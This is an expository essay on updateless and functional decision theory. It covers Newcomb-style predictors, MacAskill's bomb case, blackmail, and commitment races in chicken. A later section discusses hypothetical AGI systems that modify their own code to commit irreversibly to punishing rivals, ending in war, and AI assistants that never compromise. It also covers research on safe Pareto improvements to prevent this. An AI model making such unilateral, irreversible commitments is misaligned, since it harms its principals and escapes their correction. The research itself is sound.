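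In the next three cases, the agent needs only a constant policy, one that prescribes the same act whatever she learns. No predictor reacts to the choices of the risk-averse bettor or the viewer of the clock, and each avoids the loss by acting as she would have without the news. The agent who will learn a number from the infinite lottery can also avoid a loss by deciding to refuse the bet whatever number comes up.

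The clock also shows why the proof has to be about policies that the agent can carry out. The viewer would win every time if she could assign the right bet to each set of positions that a glance might leave open, but she can't follow that policy because she can't tell which set her glance has left open. She can't follow the rule "buy whichever bet looks worse" either, because she would have to know which bet looked worse to her, and from that she could work out whether the hand was at an odd or an even position. She can follow the rule "buy neither" without knowing which positions are open or which bet looks worse.

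Rain is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the agent regards the contents of the boxes as fixed. An updateless agent who does can look out of the window and take the white box anyway. By her prior that is worth $1, the same as not looking, so the news doesn't harm her. But in Dai's theory and FDT, an accurate forecast depends on the agent's own decision procedure, which is why they recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. On that view, the predictor in Rain in effect offers $2 for not looking and $1 for looking. If he is right 99% of the time, she expects the same amounts as an evidential agent, $1.98 without looking and $0.99 with, so she should pay up to 99 cents to avoid looking.

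This doesn't contradict the proof, since looking lowers the value of the constant policy "take the white box" from $1.98 to $0.02. But it means that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about FDT holds only for information that is free in the strict sense. Some of the information an FDT agent would pay to avoid looks quite ordinary. The predictor in Rain, for example, doesn't care about the weather and never threatens anyone.

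In the last two cases, a good policy helps only if other people can see it. In Osborne's game, an updateless Player 2 whose policy Player 1 can't see gets the same 0.3 as anyone else. Two updateless farmers can hear who will have the harvest and still share it without a contract, but only if the lucky one can tell that the other would have shared too. Even a policy that other people can see perfectly has no effect on someone who has already decided. If Player 1 commits to T before he learns anything about Player 2, she gets at most 0.3, whatever her policy.

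## Whether to keep to the policy once the facts are known

An updateless agent never loses by looking at free information, as judged by her prior. But she acts after she has looked, and by then she may know that her policy prescribes the worse act. For example, an agent who has seen the coin land heads hands over $100 knowing that she will get nothing for it. Critics say that the guarantee holds only because the theory judges her by her prior, and that by her present knowledge she is wasting money in the only world there is.

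Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny this. In one of their examples, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, which would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. If the blackmailer makes a mistake and a blackmail letter arrives, the agent still refuses, and loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the agent will sometimes get "low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations".

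### The bomb in the left box

The best-known version of the objection comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent's choice. She put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She also left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so the choice can't affect how anyone treats the agent later.

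EDT and CDT both tell her to pay the $100. MacAskill points out that FDT tells her to take the bomb. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Her prior then ranks the two policies as follows:

| On seeing a bomb in Left, she would | What the predictor almost always does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Leaves Left empty | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Puts a bomb in Left | About $100 |

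Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as it was for the hitchhiker, this policy has an expected loss of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar.

MacAskill thinks any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent who is certain what each of her acts would bring about to choose the one with the highest utility. Someone might object that nobody is ever completely certain of such things. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

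Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same objection with a victim who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim knows he will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz calls the advice to refuse "insane" because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from neutral premises.

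### What the defenders say

One reply, which Wei Dai raises in a comment on MacAskill's critique, is that the story leaves out what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The predictor will then expect Left, and the agent will lose $100 only if the predictor makes a rare mistake. An updateless agent who sees a bomb therefore takes Right, as the other theories recommend. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

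Another reply is that she should doubt the story. If she is someone who would take Left and she sees a bomb there, she is much more likely to be wrong about the predictor than to be seeing a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Such doubts matter in practice because, if D is $1,000,000, taking Left stops being the best policy once her prior probability of finding a bomb there, given that she would take Left, exceeds 1 in 10,000. But MacAskill can stipulate that she has no such doubts.

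Abram Demski, who researches updateless theories, accepts the case as MacAskill intends it. In comments, Demski compares the agent to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that making it was irrational. Demski adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. By MacAskill's own account, agents who would take Left almost never face a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also emphasizes that the prediction and the act both depend on the agent's decision procedure.

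The analogy with the gambler is incomplete because someone who has lost a bet at the racetrack has already handed over her money, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box. She is more like a gambler who bet on credit and could leave without paying, with no consequences. The odds show that the bet was a good one to make, but not that she should now pay, which is the point in dispute.

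MacAskill offers a simpler argument against judging by the prior. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Her prior favours avocado, so MacAskill thinks Demski's standard would require her to eat it. Demski replies that it wouldn't, because even by the prior, "take whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "always take avocado". As in the horse race, the best choice is the same whether judged by the prior or by what is now known.

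Dai thinks one form of the objection succeeds for humans. If the predictor simulated the agent looking at a bomb, then an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left does her no harm and saves the real agent $100, but if she is real, it kills her. A person who cares only about what happens to herself, whichever of the two she is, will take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which don't specify which person is "me". Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but had no answer for someone who says she never bound herself and now prefers to live. Dai doesn't think the problem arises for an AI, since there seems to be no reason to give one such selfish values.

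### Acting as if bound

Defenders of the prior's standpoint have three main arguments, the first of which is about commitment. If an evidential or causal agent knew in advance that she would face the two transparent boxes, she would bind herself to take only one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to perform it without the trouble and expense of binding.

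Schwarz rejects this step in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Someone who binds herself turns her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan without deciding anything. An ideally rational agent might therefore end up taking one box, although nobody could rationally decide to do so. On this view, an agent who never bound herself has no reason to imitate one who did.

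Meacham grants that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but his cohesive rule does avoid these losses. He compares the excuse that the agent just can't bind herself with a defence of CDT in another case. A man knows that Death will look for him tomorrow in whichever of two cities a reliable predictor expects him to visit. If he follows CDT, then whichever city he decides on, he will think the other is safer. Some defenders of CDT say he would have no trouble if he could choose by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict. Meacham replies that CDT still needs an answer for a man without such a coin. Schwarz sees the same parallel but is inclined to conclude that an ideally rational agent must be able both to bind herself and to choose unpredictably.

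### Should a theory recommend itself?

The second argument starts from Skyrms's 1982 observation that choosing a method for making decisions is itself a decision. A theory is self-recommending if it permits an agent to choose that same theory as her method. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) argues that a correct theory must pass this test. If a correct theory failed, it would be right in its verdict that using it is impermissible. But it can't be impermissible for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are always right. He adds that passing the test proves little, since a theory that permits every act also passes.

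Pettigrew prefers this test to examples in which a theory does badly, because a theory that fails in one situation may make up for it in others. That caution applies to both Bomb and the transparent boxes. For choices that involve no predictors, he finds that expected utility theory passes the test, but Buchak's risk-weighted theory and nearly all the rules he considers for imprecise credences fail.

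Meacham applies the test to cases with predictors. He considers only agents who expect to update correctly, keep the same values and follow their own theory. Even for these agents, EDT fails the test in the transparent boxes case, and CDT fails it in Satan's apple. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a causal agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would stop using CDT for future problems, but keep using it for problems where the predictor had already acted. An FDT agent who had received the blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT even for that one choice.

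Causal decision theorists can answer that Pettigrew's argument doesn't carry over to these cases. When there are no predictors, an agent's theory matters only because of the acts it leads her to perform. A predictor may also reward or punish her for the acts he expects, so using the correct theory could leave her worse off, just as holding a true belief could if someone fined people for it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that, by their theory's own standards, agents should replace it.

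The test also depends on when the agent applies it, because Meacham defines self-recommendation relative to a set of credences and utilities. A causal agent who has already seen the bomb rates CDT an excellent choice and UDT a fatal one, but she would have rated them the other way round by her earlier credences. An updateless agent gives the same answer at both times because she uses the same prior. This shows that CDT's verdict changes over time and UDT's doesn't, but not that the earlier verdict is right.

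### Who gets richer?

The third argument is that people who keep to the best policy do better. In the transparent boxes problem, FDT agents usually end up far richer than evidential or causal agents. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one that parents should hide from their children. They think this argument gives the other two, from precommitment and from the value of information, "their teeth". So the fact that an FDT agent needs no blindfold counts in the theory's favour only if such agents get more of what they want.

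Schwarz replies that the answer depends on whom we compare. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent finds the box full. Schwarz thinks this broader comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But the engineer's choice depends on which predictors the agent will meet.

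To show this, Schwarz describes a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. There is again $1,000 in a transparent box, and the agent can take either the opaque box alone or both. This time a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but they don't all get the same amount. If the predictions are always right, the winnings are:

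| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Would take one box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000,000 in the second, so it is the better policy only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. An updateless agent can do this calculation with her prior, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that FDT appears to do best in every "fair" problem, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. By this standard the Revenge is unfair, because the outcome depends on what she would do in another problem. Schwarz sees no important difference, since each demon rewards a disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no precise definition of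 fairness.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that the two cases aren't equally realistic. People often trust someone because they judge her honest, which resembles Newcomb's problem, but demons who punish honesty are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other. A causal agent with such values can do just as well in everyday life. For example, a man too proud to pay a blackmailer makes a poor target, whichever decision theory he follows.

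MacAskill also doubts that FDT agents take one box as often as the argument requires. A predictor might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, without modelling anyone's reasoning. FDT treats this as a mere correlation, so an FDT agent would take both boxes. Demski thinks that may be the right answer in some such cases, but agrees that saying exactly what depends on an agent's decision procedure is a serious difficulty.

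### A theory of choice or of commitment?

MacAskill suspects that FDT and CDT are answers to different questions. CDT is a criterion for which acts are right. FDT seems to identify the best procedure for an agent to run, and then to count an act as right if it follows from that procedure. MacAskill proposes judging acts, characters and rules each by their own consequences. On this view, the hitchhiker who has reached the city acts rightly if she keeps her money, but the right sort of person to be is one who would pay. Demski replies that these distinctions clarify the conflict but don't remove it. Demski thinks the best procedure should lead to the best policy, and the best policy to the best acts.

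Some people sympathetic to updateless reasoning accept a division like MacAskill's. They present updateless reasoning as a theory of what to commit to, without changing the theory of choice. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends committing now to take one box in any future Newcomb problem. A more general commitment would be to do, from today on, whatever it would have been best to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment can admit that taking the bomb is a terrible choice and still say it was sensible to become a person who would take it.

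This view is easier to believe than UDT, but it justifies keeping to a policy in fewer cases. Meacham imagines a predictor who fills the boxes before the agent is born. A causal agent with perfect powers of self-binding will still take both boxes, because nothing she does can affect their contents. UDT tells her to take one. So a commitment gives her a causal reason to keep to a policy only if the relevant predictions are still to come, while the updateless guarantee is meant to cover earlier predictions too.

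### Why listen to an earlier self?

A sophisticated chooser can reject all three arguments without being inconsistent, because she never makes a plan she expects to abandon. If she expects to take both boxes when she can see inside them, she buys the blindfold. She accepts that information can harm her, and that she pays for the blindfold because she can't control her later choices. But she fails the test of self-recommendation, because she would swap her way of choosing for an updateless one if she could do so before the prediction.

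Some philosophers go further and deny that an earlier self has any authority. As Pettigrew explains, they regard the decisions in a sequence as the work of different selves, or time-slices. If these selves collectively lose money, it doesn't follow that any one of them is irrational. Brian Hedden develops this idea into a general theory in which what an agent ought to do now depends only on her present attitudes. Her past attitudes matter only as someone else's would. On this view, the earlier self in Bomb is like an adviser who wanted to save $100 and hadn't yet seen the bomb. The agent in front of the boxes knows everything this adviser knew and more. She resembles the well-informed friend whose advice Arntzenius thinks we should follow.

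Meacham can reply that his rule doesn't require obedience to a past self. One version uses only the agent's present options and attitudes, including her opinions about what her initial credences might have been, so a time-slice theorist can't object that it appeals to the past. The theorist can still ask why it is reasonable for an agent to be guided by credences that ignore most of her evidence. Meacham answers that if "reasonable" just means maximizing expected utility by present credences, the question assumes that the standard theory is right. If it doesn't, we have to judge the rule by its verdicts about particular cases. That seems fair, but those cases include Bomb as well as Satan's apple.

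### Which prior, and how far back?

Meacham's preferred prior reflects no evidence at all, not even the fact that the agent exists. Schwarz gives an example of what this can lead to. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and could live happily without them.

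A similar problem arises if the agent's prior gave a high probability to a world that she now knows is not real. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and a predictor tosses it every day for 1,000 days. On heads he asks the agent for $100. On tails he gives her $1,000 if he predicts that she would have paid that day had the coin been two-headed. By her prior, always paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100,000 = $450,000. But if the first toss lands heads, she knows that the coin will never land tails. An updateless agent still pays $100 every day, for a total of $100,000.

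Evidence usually corrects a bad prior eventually, but it never changes the weights an updateless agent uses to rank policies. If her prior had put the chance of two tails at 90% for no good reason, she would never stop acting on that mistake in cases like this one.

It is also unclear what these weights represent. They can't be her present beliefs, because she knows that the coin isn't two-tailed. One suggestion is that they measure how much she cares about what happens in each possible world. Paying is then a sacrifice for a world she cares about, but someone who cares only about the actual world has no reason to make it. *Doubts about Updatelessness* also raises the technical worry that when the agent imagines choosing a policy, she has to stop caring about every world where she chooses a different one, so the weights change once after all.

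The same post gives a partial answer to how far back the prior should lie. Suppose a predictor will give an agent $2 if a certain bit is 1, provided that she would have paid $1 if it were 0. The two values are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $0.50. Before choosing a policy, she can look at a second bit, which has a 75% chance of matching the first. If the second bit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, that policy is worth −$0.25, so she should refuse. Looking first is therefore worth ½ × $1.25 + ½ × $0 = $0.625, which is $0.125 more than choosing a policy straight away.

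This works only if the predictor holds the first bit fixed when he considers what she would have done. If he changes both bits together, she should choose her policy before she looks. In general, she should update on everything the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy. The post proves that this never lowers her expected winnings, using Good's argument with policies in place of acts.

On this rule, the agent with the daily coin could stop paying after the first day if the predictor considered only what she would do after the tosses that had actually occurred. The rule doesn't help the unhappy father, because his existence depends on the choice he is supposed to be making. It also doesn't change the advice in Bomb, where the predictor's forecast determines whether there is a bomb.

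## Committing early against rivals who can predict you

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor follows a rule that the agent knows and can't change. When two agents can predict each other, neither has to accept the other's rule as given. Each can try to fix her own policy first and leave the other to adapt to it.

### Chicken

In the game of chicken, each driver can either swerve or dare, meaning that she keeps driving towards the other. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, value a crash at −10 for each driver, swerving against a rival who dares at −1, and daring against a rival who swerves at 0. Suppose that each loses 0.5 if both swerve. One driver's payoffs are then:

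| | He swerves | He dares |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | −0.5 | −1 |
| She dares | 0 | −10 |

She wants to do the opposite of what he does. They could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5.

She does better if she can commit to daring where he can see it, for instance by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. He then has to choose between −10 and −1, so he swerves and she gets 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports a general result by von Stengel and Zamir that covers such cases. If one player in a two-player game can visibly commit to any strategy, including a random one, before the other chooses, she gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where both choose at once.

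In a game of Chicken, the driver who commits first has the advantage. A driver who learns that her rival has already removed his steering wheel will swerve, so each driver wants to commit before learning whether the other has. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*.

### Racing to know less

Kokotajlo discusses agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts, regardless of how the present incentives came about. He calls them "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. Reputation usually restrains such agents. Even a coward won't hand over his lunch money if that would invite more bullying. But reputation may matter little when the stakes are high enough.

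Which agent is first in this race depends on how much each has learned about the other when committing, not on clock time. An agent who commits today without having thought about her rival is ahead of one who chose his policy yesterday after working out what she would do, because he has already adapted to her.

Suppose a driver thinks her rival will probably predict her policy before he chooses, but sees a 4% chance that he has already committed to daring without considering her. If her policy is to swerve whenever he has committed, a rival who predicts this will commit, so she gets −1 from either kind of rival. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, she gets 0 from a rival who predicts it and −10 from one who has already committed, for an average of −0.4. She therefore commits to daring. If he has the same beliefs about her, he commits to daring too, and each of them gets −10.

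A blindfold might protect him from her commitment. But putting it on is itself a commitment to act on what he already believes, and it works best if he makes it early and she knows about it.

Kokotajlo imagines two systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual task that people can. Each thinks for a while about game theory and then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

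The Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution are two standard accounts of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 units, and A can use all of them but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A asks for 67, its request is fair by the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard but counts as bullying B by the Nash standard.

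An obvious objection is that a system clever enough to modify itself would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking carefully. Everyone would be better off if all of them thought for longer, but each gains by committing before the others. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad that committing to it had been impossible.

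### What an act should depend on

Some researchers who had tried to combine updatelessness with learning argued in 2024 that the race to commit early continues even if an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, as Yudkowsky claims. They agree that she can safely learn anything, but think it is hard for her to decide which facts her actions should depend on.

Letting her act depend on a fact helps an agent respond well to it. A driver who swerves exactly when her rival drives straight will never crash, but her rival can make her swerve by driving straight. If she drives straight whatever he does, he can't control her this way, but she will crash into any rival with the same policy.

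She has to decide how much to let his choice affect hers before it has affected her, so she has to rely on her prior. Her prior may be poor, perhaps based on three seconds' thought about the game. Thinking for longer might improve it, but can also teach her about her rival. If she works out that he is bound to dare, she is in the same position as if she had seen him throw out his steering wheel.

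If she learns everything first and then decides what to use, that decision will already depend on what she has learned. Suppose she sees that her rival's steering wheel is gone. She gets −1 if she lets that fact affect her and −10 if she doesn't, so she lets it affect her, as her rival predicted when he threw the wheel away. She could have resolved beforehand to ignore his wheel, but then she would still have been choosing a policy by her prior.

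Agents with different priors may commit to different policies. One may expect most rivals to give way and so commit to daring, while another expects most rivals to punish such commitments and so commits to punishing them. Each policy is best by the prior of the agent who chose it, but together they lead to a crash. The researchers think no rule about what an agent lets its acts depend on is safe for every prior. They allow that most facts may be harmless in practice, and that agents might discover this before committing to anything rash.

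They also doubt that greater intelligence alone would solve the problem. As an agent improves, beating a human at Go gets easier, but beating a copy of itself does not. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

### Making bullying unprofitable

Defenders of updateless theories reply that if a driver would rather not know that her rival's steering wheel is gone, she has already found the flaw in her policy and should correct it instead of rushing to commit before she looks. UDT doesn't require her to yield to a bully just because yielding is the best response once he has committed.

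She doesn't have to dare every time, either. Suppose her policy is to offer a coin toss, but to dare with probability p if her rival has committed to daring. If he commits, he gets p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p on average, compared with −0.5 from the coin toss. So he does better to accept the coin toss if p is above 5%.

If he commits anyway, the policy leaves her worse off than swerving would. At p = 5%, her expected payoff is 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × (−1) = −1.45, compared with −1 for swerving. The next table compares three policies, assuming that a rival who predicts her policy chooses his best response to it.

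| Her policy | Rival predicts it | Rival has already committed to daring |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve if he has committed | −1 | −1 |
| Offer a coin toss, but dare just over 5% of the time if he has committed | −0.5 | about −1.45 |
| Dare whatever he does | 0 | −10 |

Let u be her credence that her rival has already committed without considering her policy. The second policy is worth about −0.5 − 0.95u. It is better than always giving in to committed rivals if u is below about 53%, so she doesn't need to be very confident that deterrence will work.

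But the third policy is worth −10u, which makes it the best of the three if u is below about 5.5%. A driver who thinks u is 4% should therefore still commit to daring. The reply is right that UDT need not yield to a bully, but UDT also recommends bullying under some priors.

If she expected rivals to use deterrence themselves, committing to dare would get her slightly less than −0.5 from each of them, so she would prefer the coin toss instead. The members of a group all have a reason to race if they expect one another to give in, but not if they expect deterrence.

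Agents who know they reason alike have another reason to hold back. If two updateless drivers are sure they will make the same choice, each compares −10 if both dare with −0.5 if both swerve, so both swerve. But agents with different histories may have no good reason to assume they will choose alike.

Deterrence raises the same question as the bomb in the left box, because a threat may arrive even though the policy made it unlikely. In Derek Parfit's 1984 example, a man enslaves the only other person on an island by threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, and his master can see that he has changed. One day the master forgets this and repeats his threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition but irrational for him to refuse. An updateless agent would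 reject that distinction.

### Different ideas of a fair share

Deterrence needs a standard of fairness, which in chicken was the coin toss. If two agents have different standards, each may try to deter what the other considers an honest offer. They can still agree most of the time. Suppose that systems A and B get nothing if they fail to agree on how to divide the 100 units. B thinks an equal split is fair, but A demands two thirds. B can refuse with a probability slightly above ¼, so that A's demand is worth just under 50 to A, slightly less than an equal split would give it. On average, B then gets about 25 instead of the 33 it would get by accepting, and together they lose about a quarter of the total.

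Critics answer that A can use the same method against B. A can treat B's standard of fairness as the offence and punish B just enough that B would have done better to adopt A's standard. Defenders say that sufficiently intelligent agents won't try to outdo each other this way, and that it won't work on them when other agents try it. But this assumes a shared view about which kinds of bargaining are fair, and the critics ask why most agents would share it.

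*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, proposes graded penalties for incompatible demands. Two agents each commit to a share of a pie before they see the other's commitment. If both demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other has above 49%. Each then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. This continues until both have 47%, so together they lose 6% of the pie. They lose more when their demands exceed the whole pie by more. If both demanded 60%, the same rule would leave them with 20% each.

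The second penalty is necessary because without it an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% from anyone who had asked for only 30%, and against anyone else it would still get as much as it would have by making a modest demand.

The post's author soon found what may be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to anyone who made an ultimatum before knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because people can't respond to an exception they don't know about, and it avoids some damaging fights. But if many agents add it, those who make ultimatums without knowing about it will win, and the race to commit first starts again. A commenter had already argued that refusing an ultimatum penalizes the earlier decision to make it. The author came to think that this argument might still work, if even an agent too simple to simulate its rival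 can anticipate enough of the rival's reasoning for the refusal to influence its decision.

### No expected harm, and a crash anyway

Neither side disputes that an updateless agent never expects free information to harm her, judged by her own prior. The driver who has committed to daring loses nothing by looking for her rival's steering wheel, since she will dare whatever she sees. If the wheel is gone, her rival is one of the 4% she already took into account.

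They dispute whether such agents do well. The proof doesn't settle this, because it doesn't compare these agents with others or require their priors to be accurate. In the crash, each driver had assigned a 4% chance to something that was certain to happen.

To the critics, an agent who commits early is like a gambler who stakes everything on each favourable bet. Her expected winnings are high, but she will probably soon lose everything. Agents who respond to what they see avoid the worst outcomes, but bullies may take most of what these agents have, so it isn't clear which kind of agent would do better in the long run.

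In chicken, whether it helps to commit early to daring depends on who else is playing. Suppose drivers meet at random and a fraction d of them always dare. The rest swerve when they meet a darer and toss a coin when they meet each other. A darer gets −10d on average, and the others get −0.5 − 0.5d. If 2% of drivers dare, darers average −0.2 and the others −0.51. If 20% do, the averages are −2 and −0.6. Darers do better only while they make up less than about 5% of drivers.

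Suppose the other drivers dare just over 5% of the time when they meet a darer. Darers then do worse than everyone else, however rare or common they are. If d is 2%, darers average about −0.69 and the others about −0.52. But a driver who sometimes dares back does slightly worse than one who always gives in to darers, unless darers can tell the two apart and leave her alone. If they can't, she alone takes the losses from deterring them, though everyone benefits.

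### Making a clash less costly

Agents may clash even when they can read each other's policies in full. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. There are three possible times. Each person's favourite is worth 3 to that person and 1 to the other, the third time is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0. The assistants are programs that can read each other's code. Each person expects the other's program to insist on its owner's favourite time but give in to a program that never compromises. Given that belief, the best choice for each is to submit a program that never compromises. Both do so, and they don't meet.

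DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest adding an instruction to renegotiate. If both programs contain it and their original choices clash, they switch to the third time, and each person gets 1 instead of 0. More generally, the paper proves that each player will be willing to settle for a payoff at least as high as her lowest in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In chicken, that lowest payoff is the −1 a driver gets by yielding. The proof assumes, among other things, that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate.

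Such an agreement could backfire if it changed how the players bargain. If they lost only 1 in a crash, daring would never be worse than swerving, and everyone would dare. The players therefore need to bargain as though they would still lose 10 in a crash.

A coin toss may also be hard to agree on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that two drivers who both expect to win will refuse it, since each expects 0 from playing the game and only −0.5 from the coin. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that makes everyone better off, or at least no worse off, however they would otherwise have played. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example for a version of chicken with different payoffs:

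| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which act is best, whatever a driver believes about her rival, so both can expect to play as they would have before. A driver who is sure of winning gets 5 under the old or new payoffs, and she doesn't have to agree with her rival about who would have won. The extra value comes from an option that one player would never normally use, which gives her nothing and the other player 8. The two agree to use it in some cases and share the gain.

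### Bargaining between AI systems

The possibility that advanced AI systems will bargain with each other motivates much of this work. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why they might handle threats worse than people do, including that they could make lasting commitments by altering their own code and that some would be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on them. Macé and colleagues worry that a race could push early AGI systems to become updateless before they have thought of some relevant possibilities.

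The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, published its plans for work on these problems in April 2026. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before either discovers that their demands conflict. The center plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni thinks it likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that advanced systems will use safe Pareto improvements without being told to. The systems might insist on incompatible versions, or they or their developers might already have made a commitment that rules such agreements out.

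## Learning by thinking, and possibilities not yet conceived

The proof that an updateless agent can't lose by looking assumes that she can list every policy and every observation, and work out what each policy would lead to. Nobody can do this. People discover the consequences of their policies by thinking, and thinking can tell them things they would have been better off not knowing. They also run into possibilities they had never thought of, to which their prior gave no probability.

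### What a calculation is worth

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, imagine a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Learning the number is worth $1 million to the agent, who thinks every number equally likely. The combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to tell her the first 20. These digits are worth nothing on the usual definition of the value of information, because they don't change her credence in any secret number. But she would clearly pay for them. If she has time to try 2²⁰ combinations (about a million), her chance of opening the safe without help is roughly one in a million, so trying is worth about 95 cents. With the first 20 digits, she is sure to open it because she has time to try every remaining combination.

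The usual definition ignores effort, so it treats her as if she could try all trillion combinations. Halpern and Pass have the agent choose a computer program instead of an act, and let her utility depend on how long the program runs as well as on what it achieves. The value of learning which e is true is then

Σₑ p(e) · max_M EU(M | e) − max_M EU(M),

where M ranges over the programs she could run. This can't be negative, for the same reason as in Good's proof.

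In another of their examples, the agent is asked whether a number is prime. She wins $1,000 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she passes. If she thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not and can only guess, she passes, so a fast and reliable test is worth $999 to her. But if the number is a random one below 2⁴⁰, it has only about a 4% chance of being prime. Saying "not prime" without thinking is then worth about $925, and the test adds only about $75.

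This approach requires the agent to be uncertain about facts that arithmetic already settles, such as whether a number is prime. Ordinary probability theory allows only a credence of 0 or 1 in such facts, so Halpern and Pass include "impossible" states, in which a number that isn't prime counts as prime. The best program also depends on when the agent picks it. If she picks it after seeing the number, the best program just prints the right answer, though she doesn't know which program that is, whereas if she picks it beforehand, she needs a method that works for every number. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), also by Halpern and Pass, notes that calculating the probabilities needed to pick a program may itself take a lot of computation, which makes it unclear what an optimal choice would be.

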